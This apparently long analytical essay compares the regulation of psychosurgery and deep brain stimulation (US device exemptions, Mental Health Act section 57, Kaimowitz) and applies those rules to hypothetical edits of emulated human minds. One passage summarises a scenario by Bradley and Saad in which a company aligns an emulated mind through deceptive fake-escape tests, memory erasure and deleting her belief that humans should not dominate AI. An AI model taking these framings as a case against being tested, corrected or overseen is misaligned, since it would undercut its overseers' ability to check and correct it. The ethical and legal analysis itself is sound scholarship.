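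*Restriction of Access to Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory OCD* argues that such refusals breach the federal law requiring equal insurance cover for mental illness. Insurers could reply that the maker admits on the label that effectiveness is unproven. But the charge of unequal treatment is hard to rebut, because the Florida doctors found that the same insurers readily paid for DBS for dystonia, a movement disorder for which the device also has only a humanitarian exemption.

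Fins was right about the evidence. An international task force of neurosurgeons and other specialists later concluded, in *Deep brain stimulation for refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD)*, that the treatment was still "emerging" and not yet established. But withdrawing the exemption would not by itself have paid for a better trial, and the few patients who could use the treatment would have lost their only way to get it.

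### Europe and the trials for depression

Medtronic also obtained a CE mark, the certification required to sell a device in the European Union, for the OCD device in 2009. According to Clinica's *Medtronic CE marks Reclaim DBS device for OCD*, the mark was Europe's first for DBS in a psychiatric illness, and the company estimated that more than 1,000 Europeans a year could benefit. The neurosurgeons' task force explains that the mark covered only the safety of one maker's electrode in and around the internal capsule. It did not establish that the treatment worked or which patients should have it.

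That certification "has not been maintained" under the current rules, according to *Functional psychosurgery in psychiatry* (Moleón-Ruiz, Álvarez de Toledo and colleagues, 2026). DBS for OCD is now mostly available at highly specialised centres or through compassionate use, which means treatment outside a trial for patients with no good alternative. National authorities, hospitals and ethics committees control access, so it differs from country to country. In Spain, doctors often need permission from the national medicines agency. Access can therefore depend on whether a manufacturer keeps its device certified, as well as on medical need.

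DBS for depression is still experimental in the United States and Europe. Earlier company trials had fallen short, but Wong and colleagues describe a meeting of experts who expected large trials to resume soon after 2022. *Best practices for clinical trials of deep brain stimulation for neuropsychiatric indications*, published in April 2025, lists the psychiatric trials active that February. In August 2026 Moleón-Ruiz and colleagues found that the results for depression were encouraging but inconsistent, and that neither American nor European regulators had given DBS for depression a status like that of DBS for OCD.

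### What device regulators do not decide

The American exemption for OCD was still in force in February 2026, when FDA (2026) approved a new solvent cleaner for manufacturing the device. The 2014 decision concerned how the company inspected the caps on the leads. These checks matter because a contaminated or badly made implant could kill someone. But FDA can make these decisions without anyone asking whether a particular patient has agreed freely.

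Device regulators judge whether a product is safe and useful enough for a group of patients with a stated condition. They do not decide who may consent for someone who lacks capacity, or whether a person in a locked ward may have the device. They also do not examine the pressure on each patient. Candidates for trials of deep brain stimulation have usually had little or no benefit from standard treatment, and some have lost hope of relief, which could lead them to accept almost any offer.

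Changes to the person are also easy to miss. A scale that measures obsessions would not detect that a patient had stopped caring about her children. FDA reviewers are allowed to consider the views of patients and their carers. Carers may notice a loss that the patient does not, but they may also welcome a change that makes the patient easier to look after.

The stated use does not strictly limit doctors either. If a doctor wants to use an exempt device for a different condition, FDA recommends following the hospital committee's requirements and lets that committee decide how much oversight to require. In a state whose psychosurgery law does not cover electrodes, a hospital could in principle allow doctors to treat aggression with the OCD stimulator.

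### The gap in England and Wales

In England and Wales, section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983 could have supplied the missing checks on consent, but it covers only operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), considers deep brain stimulation to be outside the section. A lawyer might still argue that a current that blocks a circuit destroys its functioning while the current is on.

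As a result, Pugh and colleagues explain, doctors could lawfully give a patient DBS under the Act without consent and, for the first three months, without independent approval. A surgeon would probably not implant electrodes in a detained patient who was resisting, but a clinic might turn up the current for one who already had a stimulator and wanted it off.

The Care Quality Commission wants to bring deep brain stimulation (DBS) under section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983. Scottish regulations already apply that country's psychosurgery safeguards to DBS. A Scottish patient who cannot consent but does not object can therefore have DBS if the reviewers and the court approve.

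Pugh and colleagues oppose simply extending section 57 to DBS because of the Act's exceptions for urgent treatment. Those exceptions depend on whether a treatment is irreversible or hazardous, so they would let doctors do much more without consent or independent approval with a stimulator than with a lesion. The table compares what the exceptions would allow if section 57 covered DBS with what Pugh and colleagues would allow.

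| Urgent reason | Lesion operation | Implanting a stimulator | Switching on an existing stimulator | Proposed rule for DBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To save life | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To prevent serious deterioration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| To relieve serious suffering | No | Probably not, because surgery is hazardous | Yes | No |
| To prevent violence or danger | No | Probably not, because surgery is hazardous | Yes | No |

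The last reason is the most worrying, because staff could use a patient's implant to control him. Professional guidelines reject the use of DBS for social or law enforcement purposes. The extension would also make DBS harder to obtain than electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) in ordinary circumstances but easier to impose in an emergency, because doctors can override the safeguards for ECT only for the first two reasons. This would be an odd result, since ECT has better evidence behind it.

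Their other objection, about capacity, is that section 57 mentions only a patient's ability to understand the treatment, while the Mental Capacity Act 2005 also requires that a patient be able to weigh the information in reaching a decision. Someone whose stimulator has changed what matters to her may understand every fact about it and still weigh those facts differently. The problem is greater in illnesses such as anorexia, which patients can experience as part of who they are.

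Pugh and colleagues want reviewers to certify a patient's capacity under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. They also suggest discussing the patient's reasons for treatment several times, before surgery and during stimulation, with contributions from relatives, professionals and patient advocates. A record of those conversations would show whether the patient's values had shifted.

Pugh and colleagues are right about emergencies, but they are less convincing when they argue that DBS needs a stricter capacity test than lesion surgery. They base this partly on there being little evidence that modern lesions change personality. The National Commission's studies mostly measured test scores, so the evidence may be scarce because few studies looked for such changes. Both treatments deserve the stricter test, and Pugh and colleagues accept that the 2005 Act already applies it implicitly to consent under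 section 57.

The Mental Health Act 2025 seems to have left the gap open, since it kept section 57's main requirements and its urgent exceptions. Ministers could probably add DBS by regulation, as they once added hormone implants. That would be quick, but it would also apply the urgent exceptions to DBS, which Pugh and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Does reversibility justify lighter review?

Medtronic's *Benefits and Risks DBS Therapy for OCD* advertises DBS as non-destructive and reversible. Chandler and colleagues note that DBS and lesion surgery differ in how far doctors can reverse or adapt them, which is a good argument for different rules. Oserezki worried that lobotomy took away a patient's chance of benefiting from later discoveries, but a patient with a stimulator mostly keeps that chance. The *Aden* judges' argument for overruling a competent patient is also weaker here, because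 it rested partly on irreversibility.

But switching off the current reverses only the current's own effects, and does not undo a brain haemorrhage or a marriage that ended while the patient was hypomanic. Stopping can also be dangerous. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man with OCD who improved so much under stimulation that he began dating and later married. When he forgot his charger on a four-day trip, the battery ran out, and severe OCD, depression and suicidal feelings returned over about 24 hours. Some of the worsening in Medtronic's 26 patients also followed an interruption in the current, either because the study required it or because a battery had failed.

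Reversing the stimulation also depends on someone wanting to reverse it. A hypomanic patient may enjoy the feeling and object to lowering the current. If the doctor follows her present wishes, the stimulation's effect on her mood may keep him from correcting it, but if he follows the wishes she had before surgery, he may override a competent person who has good reason to prefer her new life. A written agreement before the operation on which changes should prompt a review and whom the doctor should consult would help, though it could not settle every case.

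A single approval before surgery does not suit a treatment that doctors keep adjusting. The surgeon places the electrodes once, but the settings chosen afterward determine much of what the patient feels. Researchers are now developing stimulators that adjust themselves automatically in response to brain activity. Wong and colleagues describe work on detecting OCD distress and hypomania from brain signals so that a device could respond to them. A committee could not approve each adjustment, but it could limit the current and require a new review before doctors exceeded that limit or treated a different symptom. An operator who could retune Ana every day would need similar limits.

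Patients also depend on other people to keep the treatment going, so although it is reversible, they do not control when it ends. If a trial ends or a maker leaves the market, someone still has to supply batteries, repair broken leads and adjust the settings. The Florida patients' experience suggests that insurers may refuse to pay, and removing the implant requires another operation.

Reversibility therefore justifies some flexibility about the evidence needed to begin a trial and more respect for a competent patient's choice to take part, but not weaker checks on consent, particularly for people in confinement. DBS patients also need protections that lesion patients do not, including a firm commitment before surgery about who will maintain the device and pay for it. A hospital committee can already make follow-up a condition of using an exempt device, but FDA does not require the committee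 to secure that commitment.

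## Proposals for governing edits to emulated people

Doctors adjust a brain stimulator through a few electrodes, but an operator could in principle adjust any connection in an emulated brain. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and researchers are still working on emulating a fly's. But a few philosophers and economists have written about editing emulated people because they expect operators to have strong reasons to do it.

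### How far the research has come

The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. A month later, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) reported a model with 172,433 neurons, built from a similar map of a female fly. The model controlled a simulated body among obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources without any training. It reached only 18% when the researchers shuffled the connections between neurons, so its success depended heavily on the measured wiring.

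Minnick and colleagues also changed what the fly preferred. A simulated dopamine signal weakened synapses leading out of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells, and the fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached. In related tests, the change spread to other odours. When a second odour shared three of the trained odour's five input channels, the model's response to it fell by 70% to 96% as much as its response to the trained odour. Real flies generalise in a similar way. If human attachments overlap like this, an edit that weakened Ana's love for her daughter might also dull her feelings for her sister.

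The wiring map alone was misleading in places. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68% of a group of cells, but only 5% to 10% of those cells respond in a living fly. The researchers had to weaken one class of synapses to 15% of its original strength to correct this. A neuron that calms those cells in real flies excited them in the model because software had misidentified its chemical signal. An engineer who relied on such a map could get the direction of an edit's effect wrong.

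In March 2026 Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and its chief executive seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest, explaining that controllers trained to imitate real flies did the walking and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that even random signals could look like a fly's behaviour when sent to a body with such controllers. The foundation wants researchers to compare activity inside the model with activity in a living brain. Edits to emulated people need the same check, since a person who behaves normally after an edit may still have changed in ways their behaviour doesn't show.

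Even the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, has not been fully simulated. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an impressive simulation that includes only 136 of the worm's neurons.

A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The cubic millimetre that researchers have mapped in detail is about 0.00007% of one, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the map. Newer AI tools have cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. But a map does not show how each cell behaves, and nobody can record most of the individual cells in a living human brain.

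The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a zebrafish, and puts a human emulation decades away. AI could shorten those times by automating the research. Some projects with similar names have a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would not copy any individual's neurons, so it would not be an emulated person.

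### Protection, safety and profit

Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones, and he takes a similar approach to people. He considers emulated people extremely vulnerable, because anyone with access to the computer could copy, change or delete them, possibly without their noticing. He therefore suggests legally protecting the hardware they run on, or letting them own it, since it is in a sense their body. Ownership of the scan is less clear, because the emulated person did not exist when it was made.

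Early emulations might be demented, confused or in constant distress. Sandberg would start from medical ethics, so an operator could not delete an emulated patient if doctors could not let a biological patient in the same condition die. The operator could instead pause her and store her state, which would stop the suffering without destroying her, though he recognises that storing her forever would amount to deletion. He also suggests that people write advance directives about how their emulations should be treated. His proposals would restrict unwanted edits mainly by taking control away from the operator.

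The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned with safety. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he suggested that researchers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, because a human mind with greatly increased abilities could be dangerous if its goals were bad. He accepted that a consent form would not settle the ethics of such experiments. Strict rules might leave powerful emulations with untested motives or let less scrupulous teams take the lead, while lax rules could allow great harm. He thought this was a reason to prefer a route to advanced AI that required fewer experiments on digital people.

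Carl Shulman described a cruder method in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An organisation could run many copies of someone it trusted and regularly replace them with a saved version, before their loyalties could drift. Shulman expected competition to favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups might help solve global coordination problems, but might also override human values.

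Bostrom and Shulman put more weight on protecting digital minds in their joint paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022). They argued that a mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. They also thought consent was an unreliable safeguard if someone had engineered it, or if one unusually compliant individual could be copied to create an enormous exploited underclass. On this view, an edited worker's agreement could not by itself justify the edit.

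The economist Robin Hanson focuses more on predicting what would happen than on what should happen. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* outlines his book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which fast, endlessly copied emulations dominate the economy. Hanson expects employers to choose a small number of very productive people and copy them many times. He also expects some modest, useful adjustments to their minds, because people would not understand the brain well enough to redesign it. In his scenario, competition largely determines which versions of a person become common.

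A law that covered only edits would miss selection, which could make many edits unnecessary. Suppose an operator runs a thousand copies of Ana through slightly different months, keeps the one who has drifted furthest from her daughter and deletes the rest. Without editing anyone, the operator has obtained the same worker an edit would have produced, and has ended the lives of 999 other people.

### Making Emma safe

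Bradley and Saad (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* whether anyone could make an emulated person safe without wronging her. They imagine a company called OpenMind that builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma begins as an incoherent average of the volunteers, and the company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think clearly. It tests her in virtual worlds, often deceiving her into thinking she has escaped. Whenever she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and changes her settings. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, it deletes the belief. It also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

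Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this story, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and "stunting" (limiting someone's abilities for reasons that do not benefit her). They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and would delay the work until someone resolves the ethical problems. They think uncertainty about whether Emma is conscious would not excuse the company, because even a 1% chance that she has interests like a person's would require a justification.

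Bradley and Saad do not rule out every edit, but they put the burden of proof on the company. OpenMind might argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build emulations first. They reply that if every company reasoned this way, the companies would together create the race they feared. Compensating Emma with a great deal of pleasure would not erase the wrong either, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise would not entitle someone to punch her.

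Consent does not solve the problem either. Emma cannot consent in advance to the process that makes her able to consent, she cannot be well informed while the tests rely on deceiving her, and her mind changes so much that her consent at one stage may not last until the next. Ana's case is easier in one respect, because the woman she was copied from had settled values and could have considered a particular edit beforehand. But deception and repeated changes to her mind would undermine Ana's consent as much as Emma's.

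The story also shows how hard it would be to limit edits to those needed for safety. OpenMind resets Emma to the moment after a pleasant holiday because she does paperwork best in that state. An inspector who saw only a list of changes would struggle to tell the edits that made Emma safer from those that made her more profitable, and the company would have an incentive to describe them all as safety measures.

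### When an edit might be justified

Safety is the strongest reason for editing someone against her will. If a very fast emulated person with access to critical systems had a violent compulsion, removing it might be better for her than permanent confinement or deletion. But this does not justify creating dangerous people in order to edit them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that the safety case for emulation is weak, partly because emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI. Bradley and Saad add that a company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. Safety is therefore a better reason for narrowly editing an existing person who poses a specific threat than for shaping every new emulation.

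Relief of suffering is a more familiar reason to allow edits. Missing connections in a scan might leave an emulated person in constant dread. If she asked an engineer to remove it, a total ban would force her to choose between living with the dread and being switched off. But her operator might be the wrong judge of whether the edit worked, since Bradley and Saad point out that a company has an incentive to prevent the *appearance* of suffering. An edit that stopped her complaining would be easier to verify than one that stopped the dread, and the two might look alike from outside.

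The case for allowing an edit is strongest when the person wants the change. Someone might want to lose a craving for alcohol, or to be more patient with her children. Biological people try to change themselves in these ways through therapy, religion and drugs, and emulated people should not have less freedom to do so just because their methods work better. This argument depends on the wish being her own, so it would be much weaker if her operator had suggested the change, or would run her for fewer hours if she refused.

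The main reason to forbid edits is that the power to make them lets an operator dominate an emulated worker. An operator who can change her values can also remove her objection to being changed, so she cannot rely on protest, bargaining or refusal as a biological worker can. She would be at the operator's mercy even if the operator never edited her, and she would know that any contentment she felt might be the result of an edit.

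Another objection is that an edit may remove the person who consented to it. If Ana agreed to stop caring about her daughter, the woman who lived with the result would no longer have the concerns that made the decision difficult. Taken to an extreme, this objection would also count against growing up, since few adults share all the values they had at fifteen. It is much stronger against an edit that removes something central to a person's life in an afternoon than against one that removes a craving she has fought for years. Together, these arguments favour allowing edits that a person requests in order to overcome something she herself rejects, and forbidding edits that an operator wants for its own profit.

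### What a surgeon cannot do

Several features of software would change the risks:

- **Saved copies.** An operator could store Ana's complete state before an edit. A surgeon can save scans and notes, but not the patient as she was.
- **Trials on copies.** An engineer could edit one copy of Ana and leave an identical one alone. This would provide the comparison that the National Commission's two studies lacked, but each copy would be a person who had to live with the result. A trial of 100 copies for a month each would use more than eight years of life. It would also reveal much more about Ana than about anyone else.
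- **Exact repetition.** Two surgeons never make quite the same lesion, whereas an operator could apply an identical change to a million copies. A good edit would not depend on a skilled hand, but an unnoticed mistake would harm all of them.
- **Speed.** Someone running at a thousand times normal speed would live through almost three years in a day, so an edit could shape years of her life before an inspector arrived. Early emulations might instead be slow. Bradley and Saad mention a simplified model of a human-sized cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, that ran 600 times slower than the activity it represented.
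- **Concealment.** An edit leaves no scar, and an operator could delete Ana's memory of it along with the log. It could also pass the edit off as an economy. Linssen and Koene explain that operators would face constant choices between accuracy and computing costs, so a change in someone's character might look like a side effect of saving money.

Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards for how faithfully an emulation reproduces the original person, with a minimum set of standard tests. Repeating those tests after an edit would reveal some hidden changes. The tests would need to cover relationships and values as well as skills.

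### Restoring a saved copy

Restoring a saved copy can undo an edit, but it also discards what the edited person has gained since. If the engineer weakens Ana's attachment to her daughter in January and a court orders a restoration the following January, the operator stops the edited Ana and starts the saved one. The restored Ana loves her daughter again but knows nothing of the past year. The edited Ana is gone, along with any friendships, skills and plans she formed during that year.

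How serious this is depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. The restoration resembles severe amnesia if the saved and edited versions are both Ana, but if they have become different people, it kills one to bring back the other. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but regard deleting a whole copy as destroying a person. On either view, the loss grows with time. Ana would lose very little if she were restored after five minutes, but most of an adult life if she were restored after twenty years.

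The court could instead let both versions run, but then two women would have a claim to the same daughter, savings and name. It could pause the edited Ana, which would preserve her, but perhaps no one would ever wake her. Or the engineer could strengthen the weakened connections and leave her memories of the year alone, but this would be a second edit to her values, and she might refuse it.

Saving copies more often would not remove the problem. Bradley and Saad observe that a developer who keeps backups to avoid destroying people has to decide when to make them and how to avoid destroying the backups later. A saved copy is most useful as protection shortly after an edit, when little would be lost by restoring it.

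### Existing laws on mental integrity

Some laws already protect the mind as well as the body, but legislators wrote them for biological people. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that science and technology respect people's physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to protect brain activity and information from it. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment in ordering Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that one of its headsets had recorded from a former senator.

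The Chilean amendment could help someone whose brain a company wanted to scan. It is less likely to protect the resulting emulated person, because Chile's civil code defines persons as individuals of the human species and dates their legal existence from birth. A judge might accept that an emulation has brain activity but still find that nobody in the case had a right to its protection.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and includes a warning about employers using neurotechnology to monitor workers. It covers software as well as devices, but defines neurotechnology by its connection to the nervous system. It would therefore cover a program that alters a living brain through an implant, but probably not an emulated person's brain, unless a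 government decided that an emulated nervous system counted. Governments could still borrow its principles for a law on emulated people.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights is broader because it gives "everyone" a right to physical and mental integrity. In ordinary speech, "everyone" could include Ana, but a court would have to decide whether it did in law.

Data protection law may not protect a person who consists of data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to data about the dead, though member states can make their own rules. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that mapping a brain at the level of its synapses destroys it, and that researchers do this after death. Ana's brain data could therefore lose the regulation's protection before her operator finished the scan. To claim that protection for herself, the emulated Ana would have to persuade a court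 that she was a living person.

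## Applying the psychosurgery rules to edits of emulated people

Suppose a firm runs an emulated chemist called Ruth at 100 times human speed. When it needs her computers for something else, it pauses her, sometimes for weeks. Pausing does not hurt, but Ruth knows that one day the firm may not restart her. She dreads each pause, works badly as it approaches and keeps asking for guarantees. The firm proposes an edit that would remove only the dread. It describes the edit accurately, and she agrees.

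The edit would relieve real suffering. It would also remove Ruth's strongest reason to resist a power the firm holds over her.

No court or legislature has considered such a case. The conclusions here about Ruth, and the new rules suggested for people like her, are all inferences from the real rules for psychosurgery and the reasons behind them.

### Five results for one request

Taken literally, the psychosurgery rules would let the firm go ahead, because they concern brain tissue, lesions, electrodes or patients in state hospitals, none of which describes Ruth's case. It is more useful to ask what would happen if a legislature extended each regulatory model to software brains.

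Ruth's consent would be invalid under the Wayne County Circuit Court's reasoning in Kaimowitz. John Doe's hospital decided whether he could have a lamp, while Ruth's firm decides whether her room has any light, whom she may talk to and whether she will be running next week. Dr Watson testified that patients at Doe's hospital would try almost anything to improve their lot. He hesitated to call this coercion, because nobody had to intend it, and preferred to call it a pressure to accede. Even a polite firm would put the same pressure on Ruth. The judges also relied on the Nuremberg Code, which lets a subject end an experiment she can no longer bear, but Ruth has no means of ending anything done to her.

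The Kaimowitz judges assumed that the patient had a demonstrable brain abnormality. Ruth has none, so the case for editing her is weaker than the case for operating on Doe. But the ruling covered only experimental surgery, so the firm might try again once it has tested the edit thoroughly.

Under the National Commission's recommendations, published by the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the approvals Ruth needed would depend on how free she was. She is more dependent than most prisoners, so she should get the fullest review, by a hospital board, a national board and a court, although the firm would call her an employee, who would need only the hospital board's approval. The court would have to check that nobody had offered her extra running time for agreeing to the edit, just as it would check that a prisoner had not been promised parole.

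The reviewers would probably refuse to approve the edit. Every operation had to treat a specific psychiatric symptom or disorder, and fear of a real danger is hardly a disorder. The reviewers also had to be satisfied that non-surgical treatments had been given a fair trial. For Ruth, the obvious alternative is an enforceable promise to restart her by a fixed date. If she still dreaded pauses after that, the case for the edit would be much stronger.

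Section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* is more likely to permit the edit. It covers patients whether or not they are detained, so nobody would have to decide whether Ruth is confined. A doctor and two lay people would have to certify that she could understand the edit and had consented. The section does not expressly require them to find that she chose freely, although a careful certifier might read that requirement into the word "consented".

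The doctor would also have to find the treatment appropriate. Once the relevant part of the *Mental Health Act 2025* takes effect, this will mean the treatment has a reasonable prospect of relieving a disorder or its symptoms, or of stopping them from getting worse. The result would therefore depend on a diagnosis. If a psychiatrist called Ruth's dread an anxiety disorder, the doctor could easily certify an edit that was almost sure to work. If she had no disorder, section 57 would not apply, because it covers only treatment for mental disorder, so a healthy person would have less protection from the firm than a sick one.

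A ban like the one in New South Wales would prevent the edit even if Ruth wanted it. That would protect her if she had agreed under pressure, but it would leave her with the dread. Such a ban could also have exceptions. The *Mental Health Amendment (Psychosurgery) Regulation 2010* replaced the state's list of exempt conditions and took effect the day the government published it. A firm might successfully lobby to add "pause anxiety" to a similar list, and that exemption could take effect just as quickly.

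Under device approval, officials would evaluate the editing tool without examining Ruth. The firm would have to show that the tool lowered scores on a scale of dread without serious side effects. Wong and colleagues report that deep brain stimulation for OCD helps about 50% to 66% of patients, and deleting a fear might well do better. The American humanitarian exemption has a limit of 8,000 people a year, so officials would have to decide how to count copies. If the firm ran 10,000 copies of Ruth, her condition would be too common to qualify if each copy counted as a person, but rare enough if they all counted as one.

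| Model, extended to software brains | Result for Ruth | Deciding facts | Result if Ruth controlled her own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaimowitz | Consent invalid | The firm's control over her, and an experimental edit | Consent could be valid |
| National Commission | Fullest review, probably ending in refusal | The firm's control, no disorder and an untried alternative | Hospital board only, but the edit must still treat a disorder |
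| Section 57 | Approval likely if she has a diagnosis; otherwise no protection | The diagnosis | The same |
| New South Wales ban | Prohibited | The edit is meant to alter an emotion | The same |
| Device approval | Tool approved if dread counts as a condition | Average results across users | The same |

Who controls Ruth's computers is the most important fact in the case, even though only the first two models give a different result when she controls them herself. The firm's control pressures her to agree, and it is also what she fears. If the firm gave up the power to stop her, the pressure and the dread might both disappear. If the dread remained, reviewers would face the difficult question in *Aden v. Younger* of whether they may overrule a competent person who wants the treatment.

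### Purpose, method or effect

A legislature could define a regulated edit by its purpose, method or effect, but a firm could evade each definition.

Missouri uses a weak form of the purpose test. According to the definitions that Chandler and colleagues collected, the state counts surgery on diseased brain tissue as psychosurgery only if its "sole object" is to change behaviour. Ruth's firm could avoid such a test by saying that the edit was also meant to save computing time. The National Commission's "primary purpose" test would be harder to avoid, but the firm, like the surgeons, would hold most of the evidence about its purpose.

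Some laws also exempt treatment for physical faults in the brain. Ontario's excludes procedures for "organic brain conditions". Chandler and colleagues object that patients are no less vulnerable when their symptoms have a visible physical cause. The exemption would be especially easy to abuse with emulated people. The firm could say it was only correcting a scanner error that had exaggerated the connections behind Ruth's fear, and nobody could check this if scanning had destroyed the original brain.

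Legal definitions based on a method go out of date. Scotland's rules for deep brain stimulation describe a control unit "inserted in the chest", although surgeons sometimes put it elsewhere. A law about changing the connections in an emulated brain would have the same weakness, since the firm could avoid it by leaving Ruth's connections alone and giving her a permanent simulated sedative.

A test based on method can also cover too much. The New South Wales Mental Health Coordinating Council reproduces the state's definition, under which a lesion counts as psychosurgery only if the surgeon makes it mainly to alter thoughts, emotions or behaviour. Chandler and colleagues quote a version that applies this condition only to stimulation, so every surgical brain lesion counts unless the regulations exempt the illness being treated.

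A definition based on effects would cover the sedative, but also a bereavement, a new friend or a good book. To apply it, someone would have to measure Ruth's values before and after every change.

A combined definition would work better. The law could cover any deliberate change to an emulated person's stored state or simulated body that bypasses her senses and is likely to alter what she values, whatever the firm's stated purpose. The reference to her senses would exclude ordinary persuasion, which she can at least resist. Legislators could leave the list of exempt maintenance work to regulations, which Chandler and colleagues note are easier to amend than statutes. But the definition would not cover a firm that frightened Ruth into changing her mind, or ran several copies of her and kept the most obedient one. Those abuses need separate rules about what an operator may do to the people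 it runs.

### Consent in advance, by a copy and after earlier edits

The woman the firm copied to make Ruth might have signed a form before her scan allowing "adjustments to relieve distress". As with Ana, the form could not override Ruth's own decision, because Ruth can now decide for herself. The woman had also never been paused when she signed, so she could not have known how reasonable the fear would seem.

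The firm might instead wake a second copy of Ruth, get the copy's consent and apply the edit to both. For Ruth, this would be proxy consent. The copy knows Ruth better than any guardian could, but she is a separate person once she starts running, and consenting for herself does not entitle her to consent for Ruth.

Copies would also let a firm keep asking until someone said yes. Suppose each copy of Ruth has only a 5% chance of agreeing. If the firm asks 100 copies and their answers are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is more than 99% (1 − 0.95^100). The firm could do the same with a single Ruth by restoring her to that morning's state after each refusal, so that she forgot the conversation, and then trying a different approach.

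A firm could restore an emulated person to a version saved before she refused an edit, then ask her again. Psychosurgery laws never had to deal with this, because a doctor could not make a patient forget that she had refused. A law on edits would need to require a record of every request, kept outside the firm's control. It should also make a refusal binding for a fixed period, even if the firm restores an earlier version of the person.

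An earlier edit can also influence whether someone consents to a later one. Suppose the firm made Ruth slightly more trusting a year ago, saying this would improve teamwork. She could now understand the new proposal, feel no pressure and satisfy all three certifiers under section 57, even though the firm had partly shaped her answer.

Bradley and Saad argue that engineered consent needs stronger evidence when the treatment would normally do severe harm and mainly benefits someone else. They compare such treatment to donating a kidney to a stranger, which requires much better evidence of consent than a routine procedure for the patient's own good. Reviewers of Ruth's case should at least see a complete history of her edits. If an edit she never validly accepted could have affected her answer, the firm should have to show that she would have agreed without it.

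### Reviewers and the operator's computers

A firm that appointed its own ethics board would repeat Rodin's mistake in Detroit. Section 57 is better because the regulator appoints the certifiers. However, the doctor among them must consult two other professionals, who would probably both work for the firm.

Appointing the reviewers independently would not be enough, because they would meet whoever the firm connected them to. The firm could present a more cheerful copy, or restart the interview until it went well. Ruth might also doubt that the reviewers were real. Someone who had experienced the fake escapes in Bradley and Saad's story of Emma would have good reason to tell every supposed inspector what the company wanted to hear.

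Reviewers would therefore need control of the computers during the interview. The National Commission's rule that review take place outside the confining institution would mean moving Ruth to computers that the firm could not watch or interrupt. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from her entire file, could show that nobody had altered the file since an outside body last recorded the code, but it could not rule out earlier tampering.

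Ruth would also need protection after the interview, because if she refused the edit she would go back to the firm that proposed it. The National Association for Mental Health told the Commission that a patient should have a lawyer at the final decision about surgery. Ruth's lawyer should also be able to reach her after the interview.

Bradley and Saad consider having the company appoint a welfare officer to defend Emma's interests. They think this may be necessary but far from sufficient, partly because the company cannot guarantee how she will be represented wherever its customers use her. A welfare officer paid by the company would also find it hard to oppose an edit that made all its workers more productive.

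### Waiting times on two clocks

At 100 times human speed, Ruth would live through 300 days during California's 72-hour wait between consent and surgery. If the law measured the wait in her time, it would end after about 43 minutes of ordinary time. Victoria's deadlines for its tribunal and for outcome reports raise the same problem over longer periods.

| Rule | Ruth's experience if the law uses calendar time | Calendar time if the law uses Ruth's time |
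|---|---|---|
| California's 72-hour wait | 300 days | 43 minutes |
| Victoria's tribunal deadline of 30 business days (about 42 days) | 11.5 years | 10 hours |
| Victoria's first outcome report, due within three months | 25 years | 22 hours |
| Victoria's second outcome report, due by twelve months | 100 years | 3.7 days |

A waiting period gives the patient time to think, as she experiences it, and gives other people calendar time to object. Gabe Kaimowitz could not have challenged the Detroit experiment in 43 minutes. But counting only calendar time could leave Ruth in dread for more than a decade of subjective time while a tribunal arranged a hearing.

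Pausing her until the reviewers were ready, as the firm might suggest, would impose what she fears. It would be better to slow her to human speed, if she agreed, so that she and the reviewers would all experience the same 72 hours. The firm would lose about 297 days of her work, which is a good reason not to let it set the timetable. Outcome reports should be scheduled according to the time she experiences, with the first due soon enough to correct a mistake before she had lived with it for years.

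### One edit and 10,000 copies

Psychosurgery was rare enough for reviewers to consider each patient. American surgeons performed roughly 400 operations a year in the early 1970s. If Ruth's firm wanted to edit 10,000 copies of her, a system built to review that many cases a year would need 25 years. For copies running at 100 times human speed, the last one would wait 2,500 years of her own time.

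The staffing problem is more manageable. If three reviewers each spent three hours on each of the 10,000 copies, the work would take 90,000 hours, or about a year for 50 full-time reviewers. Individual review would be expensive, but a firm with that many chemists could afford to pay a regulator for it, so cost alone does not justify giving it up.

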